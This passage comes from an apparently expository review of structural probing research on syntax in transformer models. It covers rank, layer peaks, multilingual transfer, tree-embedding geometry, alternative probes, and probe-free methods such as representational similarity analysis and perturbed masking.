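As an informal illustration using subject–verb agreement, the blog post shows the probe's predictions from BERT-large for four sentences, each with more nouns between the subject and the verb than the last. The subject and verb stayed close in the predicted geometry, even though the predicted trees contained mistakes such as linking "the" to a verb. The result was largely the same when the verb disagreed with its subject in number, so the probe was probably not just pairing the verb with a noun that agreed with it. Four sentences can't establish how general this is, and the post leaves a full study to later work.

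### How much of the hidden state the probe needs

The probe's rank is the number of independent directions it can use, which cannot exceed the number of rows in B. For ELMo and both sizes of BERT, UUAS stopped improving once the rank reached 64 or 128. Hidden states have 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, so 64 directions are about 8% and 6% of the total, respectively. Limiting B to 64 rows also shrinks the BERT-base probe from about 590,000 parameters to about 49,000.

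Hewitt and Manning had expected a result like this, since a model has to store much more than syntax. They could not explain why three models of different sizes and designs all needed about the same rank.

A low rank shows that this probe needs only a small number of directions in the hidden state to predict the distances as well as it can. It doesn't show that those directions encode only syntax. The same 64 directions may also carry information about word meaning or position, and the remaining directions may hold syntactic information in a form the probe can't use.

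### Newer and larger models

Larger models have not scored higher. Vigneaux and colleagues trained rank-64 probes on five models, using Hewitt and Manning's procedure and the Penn Treebank. They took vectors after each layer and, in three of the models, also between the attention step and the feed-forward network.

| Model | Direction of attention | Layers | Best UUAS (%) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
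| BERT-base | Both | 12 | 81.5 | Within layer 8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Both | 12 | 78.8 | After layer 9 |
| GPT-J-6B | Backwards only | 28 | 78.3 | After layer 8 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Backwards only | 12 | 77.6 | Within layer 8 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both | 22 | 76.2 | Within layer 15 |

Comparing GPT-J with GPT-2 is the fairest test of the effect of size, because both generate text from left to right. GPT-J is about 50 times as large but scores only 0.7 points higher. Vigneaux and colleagues trained one probe at each point in each model and did not measure how much the scores vary between training runs, so this gap may be due to chance. BERT-base's lead of 3.2 points over GPT-J is more substantial. BERT can use the whole sentence when it computes each hidden state, which may make the tree easier to read, but ModernBERT can do the same and scored lowest.

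These scores come from the treebank's development set, whereas Hewitt and Manning used the test set. This difference and the extra measuring points may explain why BERT-base's score rose from 79.8% to 81.5%.

Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe's best UUAS was 9.3%, and a random tree over 20 words would average 10%, so it recovered essentially no structure. This suggests that a model needs ordered text to develop a tree that a probe can read. However, even context-free word vectors scored 26.8% in 2019, and the shuffled model's hidden states should at least identify the words, so something besides missing syntax may also have lowered the score.

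The 13 models that Chen and Chin probed are newer, and several are larger than GPT-J. Their best UUAS ranged from 56% to 67%, and their best distance correlations from 0.65 to 0.76. All of these scores are below BERT-base's 2019 results, but Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which has more varied text and uses Universal Dependencies annotation.

The annotation scheme is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) reported a UUAS of 80.1% for English sentences annotated with Universal Dependencies. Backward-only attention alone doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-2 and GPT-J have it and scored about 78% on the Penn Treebank. The studies also differed in how they prepared vectors and trained probes, and none tested both BERT and Chen and Chin's 13 models with the same procedure. The low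 scores are therefore not good evidence that newer models represent syntax less clearly.

### The peak in the middle layers

Syntactic distance is usually easiest to read in a model's middle layers. Scores peak around layer 7 or 8 of 12 in BERT-base, and around layer 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Chen and Chin found the same overall pattern in all 13 of their models, with scores rising from the input to a plateau in the middle and then declining moderately towards the output.

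The exact position of the peak varies. Agarwal and colleagues trained structural probes on every layer of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's input vector from its later hidden states. In most of the models whose layer-by-layer scores they plotted, the best layer was in the first half. The largest T5 model, with 3 billion parameters, was an outlier because most of its layers scored poorly but layer 13 exceeded 70%. Researchers who tested only one or two layers of that model could easily have concluded that syntax couldn't be read from its hidden states.

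The pattern extends beyond structural probes. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to recover, the middle layers were the most common answer. The reviewers caution that the studies describe syntactic information as stronger in these layers, but don't claim that other layers have none. They also found that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places.

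The same review found that 85% of 147 probing studies recovered some kind of syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues note that publication bias may have raised that figure. The evidence is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the individual results in their database, or 58% with its variants included, and 69% of the articles studied only English.

In BERT, syntactic scores rise over some of the same layers where word positions stop being readable, a loss that Lin and colleagues observed from layer 4 onwards. The scores may decline near the output because the training task requires the last layers to prepare a prediction of a specific word. Lequeu and colleagues found evidence of such an effect for position, but the studies of syntactic distance have not tested for it.

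### Which parts of the tree appear first

A single UUAS for each layer hides differences between parts of the tree. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked whether BERT builds small phrases before it connects them to the main verb. In "The concert caused a major stir", they call the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" the macro-structure, and the links inside "the concert" and "a major stir" micro-structures.

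For each layer ℓ, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of the hidden states from the input up to ℓ, with the weights learned during training. They then calculated S(ℓ), the share of a given set of edges that the probe recovered. The "expected layer" for those edges is the average layer at which the improvement occurs, weighted by the size of each improvement:

E = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)],

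where L is the last layer. Suppose the score for subject phrases goes from 50% at the input to 70% after layer 1 and 90% after layer 2, and then stays there. Half of the improvement comes at layer 1 and half at layer 2, so the expected layer is 1.5.

Someya and colleagues took 50,000 automatically parsed single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and divided them into four groups according to what depended on the main verb. In every group, and in both sizes of BERT, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer. BERT therefore appears to work from the bottom up, with phrases becoming readable in earlier layers than the structure of the clause. Overall UUAS did not decline in the last layers, because each average still included the middle layers.

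Linear distance complicates this conclusion because links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering links between distant words. They take this as support for bottom-up construction, but the same results could arise if BERT connected nearby words before distant ones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing phrase-internal and clause-level links of equal length.

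The order may also be specific to models like BERT. In two sizes of GPT-2, the expected layers for micro- and macro-structures were close together, which suggests that the two kinds of structure develop in parallel. Someya and colleagues point out that GPT-2 also builds structure word by word as it processes text, which comparing layers can't capture.

They also looked for a link between when the macro-structure appears and BERT's mistakes. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher score in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The macro-structure tended to appear earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, and later in BERT-large's failures than in its successes.

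Someya and colleagues suggest that a certain range of layers is best for connecting the subject to the verb. This is still speculative, because it is based on only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns.

### Languages other than English

Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied the structural probe to a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They tested it on 11 of those languages, using Universal Dependencies trees. One baseline kept the model's trained word and position vectors but replaced its attention layers with random ones. This is a closer comparison for a transformer than the random recurrent layer used as a baseline in 2019.

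The table gives UUAS in per cent. The last two columns show how well a probe worked on a language it was not trained on.

| Language | Adjacent words linked | Random layers | Probe trained on same language | Probe trained on best other language | Probe trained on all 10 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
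| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| **Average** | **47.9** | **52.9** | **76.8** | **68.5** | **70.4** |

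A probe trained and tested on the same language beat the better of the two baselines in every case, by 22 points on average. The margin ranged from about 16 points in Arabic, where the baseline of linking adjacent words already works well, to 28 in German. As in English-only BERT, the best results came from layer 7 or 8, and a probe rank of 64 or 128 was enough.

The transfer results suggest that the model represents syntactic distance in similar directions across languages. A probe trained on the ten other languages kept about 70% of the average improvement over the baseline, but only about a third on Chinese. Transfer was better between languages whose probes had found similar directions. The ranking of languages by the angle between those directions had an average correlation of 0.78 with their ranking by UUAS.

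The directions also carry information about grammatical type. Chi and colleagues subtracted each dependent's mapped vector from its head's and plotted the differences. Links of the same type, such as subjects or adjectival modifiers, tended to cluster, even across languages. The probe had learned only from distances, without labels for these types.

Finally, they checked whether the probe depends on a fixed word order. French places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first recovered 84% of the links to French adjectives before the noun and 86% of those after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective second recovered 87% and 88%. The probes had evidently not learned that an adjective must come on one side of the noun. They could still have relied on linear distance, though, because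 an adjective next to its noun is at distance 1 on either side.

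## Why does squared distance suit a tree, and which other geometries fit?

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distance worked better than ordinary distance in their probe. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Squared distance can match any tree exactly, while ordinary distance can match only the simplest trees.

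### A perpendicular step for every edge

The words in a tree can be positioned so that the squared distance between any two of them equals the number of edges between them. The root is at the origin, and each edge has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Each word is at the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root to that word.

To prove this, take two words x and y that are m edges apart, at positions f(x) and f(y). Subtracting one position from the other cancels every edge that both paths from the root share. This leaves only the m edges on the path between the two words, each with a plus or minus sign:

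f(x) − f(y) = ±e<sub>1</sub> ± e<sub>2</sub> ± … ± e<sub>m</sub>.

The vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of this sum is 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m. Coenen and colleagues therefore call the arrangement a Pythagorean embedding.

Four words from the example sentence are joined by three edges, each with its own vector. The root, "rusty", is at (0,0,0). "Keys" is one edge away at (1,0,0), and "cabinet" is one edge beyond "keys" at (1,1,0). "Are" attaches to "rusty" by the third edge, at (0,0,1). The positions of "cabinet" and "are" differ by (1,1,−1), which has a squared length of 3, equal to the number of edges between them. "Keys" and "are" differ by (1,0,−1), which has a squared length of 2, and they are 2 edges apart. The ordinary distances, about 1.73 and 1.41, don't match the edge counts.

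No arrangement of the words, in any number of dimensions, makes the ordinary distances correct for the full sentence. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree: "the", "cabinet" and "rusty". "The" and "cabinet" should each be 1 from "keys" and 2 from each other, which is possible only if "keys" is halfway between them on a straight line. For the same reason, "keys" must be halfway between "the" and "rusty". But then "cabinet" and "rusty" are at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Ordinary distance works only for chains, in which no word has more than two neighbours.

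Powers between 1 and 2 also fail if a word has enough neighbours. For example, a power of 1.5 fails for a word with five, by Coenen and colleagues' argument. Squaring therefore uses the lowest power that works for every tree. Higher powers can also fit any tree, but the researchers know of no simple way to describe the resulting arrangements.

Hewitt and Manning note that taking the square root of the predictions after training changes neither the predicted tree nor the rank correlations, because the order of the distances stays the same. The choice matters during training because no set of points can have ordinary distances that match the tree distances. The theorem explains why squared distance is a sensible target, but it is not evidence that BERT represents trees, because it holds for any tree over any words, including a random one.

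### A chain of words is also a tree

The theorem also applies to the chain that links each word to the next. If each step along the sentence is a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between the i-th and j-th words is |i − j|. A probe of the same form can therefore fit linear distance, and only the training targets determine which distance it is trained to fit.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained a variant of the structural probe on BERT-large to predict linear and syntactic distance. The best distance correlation was 0.979 for linear distance, at layer 4 of 24, and 0.842 for syntactic distance, which was clearest in the upper middle layers. So a squared-distance probe trained to predict linear distances can succeed even if the hidden states contain only word order.

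### Fitting trees into few dimensions

The exact arrangement needs one dimension for each edge, or 19 for a 20-word sentence. A 64-dimensional probe can therefore fit any one sentence of up to 65 words. But the same map has to work for every sentence, and a model can't reserve a separate direction for every pair of words that might be linked.

Random directions can avoid this problem, because two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues describe a "random branch embedding", in which each word's position is its head's position plus a random vector with an average squared length of 1. To place a word, the model would need to know only where its head is.

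The squared distance between words m edges apart is then m on average, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d) in d dimensions. The paper prints a different formula with an undefined symbol, but this one follows from its definitions. With 64 dimensions, the typical error is about 0.18 for words 1 edge apart, 0.35 for 2 edges and 1.06 for 6 edges. Linked words would usually be distinguishable from unlinked ones, but distances of 6 and 7 would be hard to tell apart. These errors would double with 16 dimensions. This could help explain why UUAS stops improving at a rank of about 64 or 128, though it doesn't show that BERT builds trees this way.

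Limisiewicz and Mareček measured how accuracy falls as the number of dimensions shrinks. Their probe needed 189 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions to reach its full correlation of 0.842 with syntactic distance. When a penalty pushed it to use fewer dimensions, the correlation was still 0.835 with 76 dimensions, but fell to 0.784 with 21 and 0.746 with 14. Linear distance needed far fewer dimensions, reaching a correlation of 0.970 with 11. A single dimension was enough to rank words by their depth in the syntax tree with a correlation of 0.822.

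BERT's fitted trees also depart systematically from the ideal, in which every edge has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues found that average squared lengths in layer 16 of BERT-large ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Links to verb particles, such as "up" in "give up", were among the shortest, and links to passive auxiliaries among the longest. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax contains quantitative information that an ordinary dependency tree leaves out. The differences could also arise because the probe fits some relations worse than others.

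### Changing the probe's distance

Several researchers have changed how the probe computes its prediction of syntactic distance. The table compares three such probes with the linear probe from the same study.

| New probe | Model | English treebank | UUAS: linear (%) | UUAS: new (%) | Correlation: linear | Correlation: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | BERT-large | English Web Treebank | 82.3 | 82.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
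| Kernel | Multilingual BERT, last layer | Universal Dependencies | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Hyperbolic | BERT-base, layer 7 | Penn Treebank | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Hyperbolic | BERT-large, layer 16 | Penn Treebank | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe splits the linear map into a rotation and a rescaling. Any matrix B can be written as UDV<sup>T</sup>, where U and V<sup>T</sup> only rotate or reflect the space and D stretches or shrinks each coordinate. U doesn't affect distances, so the probe learns only V<sup>T</sup> and one scaling number for each coordinate. It can express the same distances as the linear probe, which is why the scores are almost equal.

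The orthogonal structural probe lets several tasks share one rotation, so researchers can see which coordinates each task uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained it jointly on syntactic distance, linear distance and other targets at layer 16. Syntactic distance used 126 coordinates and linear distance used 70. They had 23 in common, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Syntactic distance shared no coordinates with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, although about 16 would be expected by chance. This separation was almost absent in the last layer.

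The orthogonal probe was also slightly worse at memorising random trees. On its training data, its correlation with random distances was 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the linear probe.

The kernel probe is meant to detect syntax that a linear map would miss. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors as if a non-linear transformation had first moved them into another space. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried three kernels, and only the radial basis function (RBF) kernel consistently improved UUAS. With this kernel, the squared distance is

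d(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. The matrix B is the same size as before, so the kernel probe has no more parameters than the linear one.

UUAS rose in all six languages that White and colleagues tested, with gains ranging from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They also pointed out that the RBF kernel resembles the attention formula if the mapped vectors all have the same length.

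But the formula undermines this conclusion, because the kernel distance always increases when the linear probe's distance, ‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖², increases. For any given B, the two probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe using the B that the kernel probe learned would produce the same tree and get the same UUAS. The improvement must come from training, which found a better B for this purpose, and not from information that a linear map can't reach.

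White and colleagues' explanation for why the distance correlation fell in three of the six languages fits this account. The squared kernel distance never exceeds 2, so the probe can't match large syntactic distances, and training concentrates on separating linked words from the rest. That helps UUAS but not the ranking of distant pairs. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they changed only the training objective. The linear probe may also have been a weak baseline, because White and colleagues' formula for it uses ordinary distance instead of squared distance.

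Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe because they found its distance calculation unclear. They built a simpler RBF probe and tested it on the English Web Treebank. In the last layer, the RBF probe scored 69.7% on BERT-base and 60.8% on BERT-large, compared with 66.7% and 60.1% for a linear probe. Because their function differs from the original, these small gains neither confirm nor refute the earlier result.

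The hyperbolic probe in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) makes a more fundamental change by replacing flat space with curved space. The motivation is how quickly trees grow. If every word had two dependents, each level of the tree would have twice as many words as the one above. The volume of a hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which leaves room to keep the branches apart.

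Their probe places words inside a ball of radius 1, where distances stretch towards the edge. A point halfway from the centre to the edge is a hyperbolic distance of 1.1 from the centre, and a point nine-tenths of the way is 2.9 from it. Two points that are both nine-tenths of the way out, in perpendicular directions, are 5.2 apart, which is 88% of the length of the route through the centre, compared with 71% in flat space. The shortest route between two branches is therefore almost as long as the route through their common ancestor, which is the only route in a tree.

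The hyperbolic probe used 64 dimensions and beat the linear probe on BERT by up to 4.2 points of UUAS. The gains were larger for longer sentences and for link types that tend to span more words. The best curvature was about −1, and as the curvature approached 0, the probe's scores approached the linear probe's. Unlike the RBF kernel, hyperbolic distance can rank pairs of points differently from the linear probe's distance, so the same mapped points can produce a different tree.

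Chen and colleagues checked whether the probe was simply a better parser by applying it to hidden states without syntactic information. It scored slightly lower than the linear probe on context-free word vectors (25.8% against 26.8%) and on word order alone (45.7% against 48.9%). However, they did not report a result for the random recurrent layer, the strongest baseline in Hewitt and Manning's study.

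Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that hyperbolic space can make it easier for a probe to learn syntax. They added a trainable recurrent layer to both the flat and hyperbolic probes so that each could combine information from different words. On context-free vectors, the flat probe then reached 68.4% and the hyperbolic probe 74.1%. Those vectors contain no tree, so the 5.7-point advantage must come from the probe. The hyperbolic probe's gain on BERT could therefore reflect BERT's geometry, a probe that learns more easily, or both. Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic.

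The theorem is another reason for caution, because it shows that squared distance in flat space can represent any tree exactly, without curvature. The hyperbolic probe also squares its distances, so it doesn't directly test whether unsquared hyperbolic distance matches the tree.

### Adding labels and directions

Syntactic distance leaves out which word is the head and what kind of relation links two words. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) added both with a second linear map, which estimates the probability of each of 37 relations between a word and its head, such as subject, object or article, including "root".

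The probe starts from the word most likely to be the root. It then repeatedly adds the unattached word closest to any word already in the tree and assigns that word its most probable label. Every edge points away from the root, so if the probe correctly picks "rusty" as the root, the edges show that "keys" depends on "rusty" and "cabinet" depends on "keys". A wrong root can reverse the direction of several edges.

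Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained the labelled probe on multilingual BERT in 13 languages. On average, it found the correct head for 67% of words, and the correct head and label for 60% (the labelled attachment score, or LAS). An earlier probe, which used tree depth to find the direction of each dependency, scored about 3 points higher on heads but gave no labels. A full parser that also adjusted BERT reached 91% on heads and 88% LAS, but it trained 183 million parameters, compared with the labelled probe's 127,000.

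The labelled probe does not improve the distances, and its labels partly reflect word identity. It predicts a word's relation from that word's hidden state alone, so it can label a word like "the", which is almost always an article, just by recognising the word. In English, it identified the linking verb relation 85% of the time, because the verb is almost always "be". In Japanese, where more words can fill this role, accuracy was 65%. But the probe also identified many subjects, which requires some information about context because the same noun can be a subject or an object.

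*Sort by Structure* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) tested whether the labelled probe's linear form caused it to miss syntactic information. The probe had scored poorly on RemBERT, a multilingual model that made an excellent parser after further training, so the researchers trained a non-linear parser on RemBERT's frozen hidden states. In eight of nine languages, this parser did worse with RemBERT than with two other multilingual models. In English, its LAS was 56 with RemBERT and 74 with multilingual BERT. In this case, the probe's linear form did not cause its low score, and most of RemBERT's later success came from the further training.

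Chi, Hewitt and Manning found that links of the same type have similar difference vectors, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) cites as a possible explanation for the tree geometry. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) made this pattern a training goal for their polar probe. The length of the mapped vector between two words gives their syntactic distance, as before, and its direction gives the relation.

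The probe learns one matrix from two objectives. The first is the usual distance error, and the second pushes the cosine similarity between pairs of true edges towards 1 if they have the same type and towards 0 if they don't. The vector between "keys" and "rusty" should therefore line up with the one between any other subject and its head. Averaging the vectors for each type gives a reference direction. To classify a new edge, the probe finds the reference direction most nearly parallel to it. Whether the edge points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

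Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well direction separates the relations by calculating how often two edges of the same type were more similar than two edges of different types. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%, while a polar probe on an untrained model scored 50%, which is chance. The original hidden states scored 80% without any probe, perhaps because words of the same part of speech cluster together. The structural probe therefore discards some of the information about relation types in the hidden states.

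At layer 16, the polar probe's LAS on the English Web Treebank was higher for BERT-large (70.2) than for two newer models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 (62.9) and Mistral (60.6). The polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's, so direction adds information about relations without making the distances more accurate.

The polar and Pythagorean arrangements can't both be exact. In "old rusty keys", both adjectives modify "keys" in the same way. If their edges had the same length and direction, "old" and "rusty" would be at the same point, although they are 2 apart in the tree. If two such edges have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the squared distance between the adjectives is 2 − 2c, which matches the tree distance of 2 only when c is 0. The polar probe pushes c towards 1. Its UUAS did not fall, so the conflict seems to do little harm to link recovery, but UUAS doesn't measure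 how much the conflict distorts the distances between words that aren't linked.

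## What do methods without a trained probe show?

A structural probe learns from thousands of annotated trees, so some of the structure it recovers may come from that training rather than from the model. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason for developing a method without a trained probe.

A trained probe can also make a minor feature look important, because training finds the directions in the hidden states that best fit the target and ignores the rest. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, found an example in small recurrent networks that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). One network had learned to evaluate the expressions. A regression trained on its hidden states predicted the depth of each expression's parse tree with a correlation of 0.70, but the same kind of regression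 reached 0.80 on an untrained network. In the trained network, similarities between whole hidden states had a correlation of only 0.05 with similarities in depth.

### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of representations without mapping one onto the other. Researchers take a set of items, such as sentences, and calculate how similar each pair is, first using the model's vectors and then using something they understand better, such as parse trees. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. The method comes from neuroscience, and *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) uses it to compare syntactic structure in language models and the human brain.

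Chrupała and Alishahi compared whole sentences rather than pairs of words. They took the constituency trees of 2,002 sentences from the English Web Treebank and replaced every word with the same placeholder, so that shared vocabulary couldn't make two trees look alike. They then counted the fragments that each pair of trees had in common, using a function called a tree kernel. The tree for "the apple", for example, contains six fragments, ranging from a single labelled word to the complete noun phrase. If K(s, t) is the count for trees s and t, their similarity is

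K(s, t) / √(K(s, s) · K(t, t)),

which is 1 for identical trees and 0 for trees with nothing in common. A setting called λ controls the weight of larger fragments. All fragments count equally when λ is 1, and larger ones count less when it is 0.5.

The model's side of the comparison was BERT-large's hidden state for a special token at the start of the input. Researchers often treat this hidden state as a summary of the sentence.

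| Sentence representation | RSA score, λ = 0.5 | RSA score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Untrained BERT, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained BERT, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Trained BERT, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Word counts contain no information about word order, but they score 0.18 when small fragments get the most weight, presumably because sentences with similar words and lengths tend to have similar trees. The trained model scores 0.18 or 0.25 higher than the untrained one, depending on λ. Adding a trained regression to the method raised the trained model's score to 0.70 at λ = 0.5, but it also raised the scores of the untrained model and the word counts to 0.53 and 0.50.

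These results suggest that BERT's sentence vectors reflect the overall shape of a tree. They don't test whether the hidden states of two words reflect the distance between the words.

Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, came closer to that question by applying RSA to individual words. They asked whether BERT's hidden state for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than it reflects another noun that is closer to the verb. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", which has the same structure as the sentence about the keys, "doctors" is the subject and "cars" is the closer noun.

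RSA can compare the hidden states for "are" in three sentences that begin "The doctors by the cars are", "The doctors by the trees are" and "The pilots by the cars are". If the hidden states mainly reflect the subject, they should be most similar in the two sentences about doctors. If they mainly reflect the nearest noun, they should be most similar in the two sentences that mention cars.

For each hypothesis, Lepori and McCoy represented every sentence with context-free vectors for its verb and one noun, then made a table of the similarities between sentences. The noun was the subject, the nearer noun or, as a baseline, a noun that did not appear in the sentence. They compared these tables with one from the last layer of BERT-base, using 100 random samples of 200 sentences. The two nouns in each sentence were either both singular or both plural, and any noun could appear in either position.

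They used the same method to test whether a pronoun's hidden state reflects the noun it refers to. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the politician. If "him" replaces "himself", it can refer to the person but not the politician.

| Hidden state | Grammatically linked noun | Other noun in the sentence | Noun not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
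| Verb after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Pronouns like "himself" | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Pronouns like "him" | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The linked noun gave the best match in every case, and the differences were small but consistent across samples. The other noun always matched better than a noun from outside the sentence, so the hidden states reflect both nouns. The linked noun is the nearer one for "himself" and the farther one for "him", which rules out a general preference for near or far nouns. However, all the sentences in a set followed the same pattern, so a separate word-order rule for each pronoun would produce the same results.

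Lepori and McCoy also trained classifiers to decide whether another word was the verb's subject, given the verb's hidden state and a context-free vector for that word. The classifiers did no better than always answering "no". This is weak evidence against trained probes, because a linear classifier of this kind only adds a score for the verb to a score for the candidate word and can't check whether the word matches the verb.

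In a further experiment, Lepori and McCoy found that BERT's vector for the whole sentence reflected the main verb more than any other word, as one might expect if the verb is the root of the syntax tree. But the vector also reflected the object more than the subject, which they could not explain. Distance from the root can't account for the difference, because the subject and object are both one step from the verb.

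### When a few dimensions dominate

The result of a similarity analysis depends on the measure used. Cosine similarity, the most common choice, can be misleading because a transformer's hidden states tend to point in the same general direction regardless of the words they represent.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this shared direction by comparing randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average similarity of 0.99, two words with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words from the similarity scores in that layer. After this correction, words from the same sentence were still more similar than random words in BERT, but hardly more similar in GPT-2.

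Subtracting the same number from every similarity doesn't affect an RSA score, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. A bigger problem for RSA is that a few dimensions can determine which pairs look similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without their first component they are at right angles.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such dominant dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers. They split the cosine formula into one term per dimension and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In BERT's next-to-last layer, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the average similarity. When they removed it, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variation in the original ones, so cosine similarity had depended almost entirely on that dimension.

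Straight-line distance can have the same problem. In layer 7, removing the five most variable dimensions left distances that explained only 4% of the original variation in GPT-2, compared with 98% in BERT.

The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity often responded strongly to full stops or to the first token. Cosine similarity can therefore partly reflect position, as it also does in models without position encodings. Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 barely changed the model's predictions, so a dimension can dominate cosine similarity while having little effect on what the model predicts.

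Standardising the hidden states reduces the problem. This means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary by the same amount. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The last layers also did about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning near the output had come largely from measuring similarity without standardising.

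The same could be true of syntax. Chrupała and Alishahi's RSA scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 of BERT's 24 layers and then fell. They used cosine distance, so dominant dimensions may have contributed to the fall. Lepori and McCoy's results are less vulnerable to this problem because they compared vectors with Spearman's correlation, which replaces extreme values with ranks. A structural probe can learn to give dominant dimensions little weight, so its peak in the middle layers is also less likely to be an artefact of them.

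However, standardising gives equal weight to dimensions that the model hardly uses and dimensions that are essential to its predictions.

### Changing the sentence

Another way to avoid training a probe is to alter a sentence and measure how the hidden states change. Wu and colleagues did this by masking words in BERT-base's input. To measure the impact of "keys" on "rusty", for example, their method first masks "rusty" and records the hidden state at its position. It then masks "keys" as well and measures how far that hidden state moves. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of impacts, which a standard parsing algorithm can turn into a tree.

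On 1,000 English sentences with Universal Dependencies annotation, these trees had a UUAS of 52.1%, compared with 39.9% for linking each word to the next. The margin was smaller when the links also had to point in the right direction. The trees then scored 41.7%, the word-to-next-word baseline 35.0%, and a randomly initialised BERT 10.2%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the method mostly recovers simple, local relations. They also found that some apparent errors were reasonable alternatives, such as treating "on" rather than "Sunday" as the head of "on Sunday".

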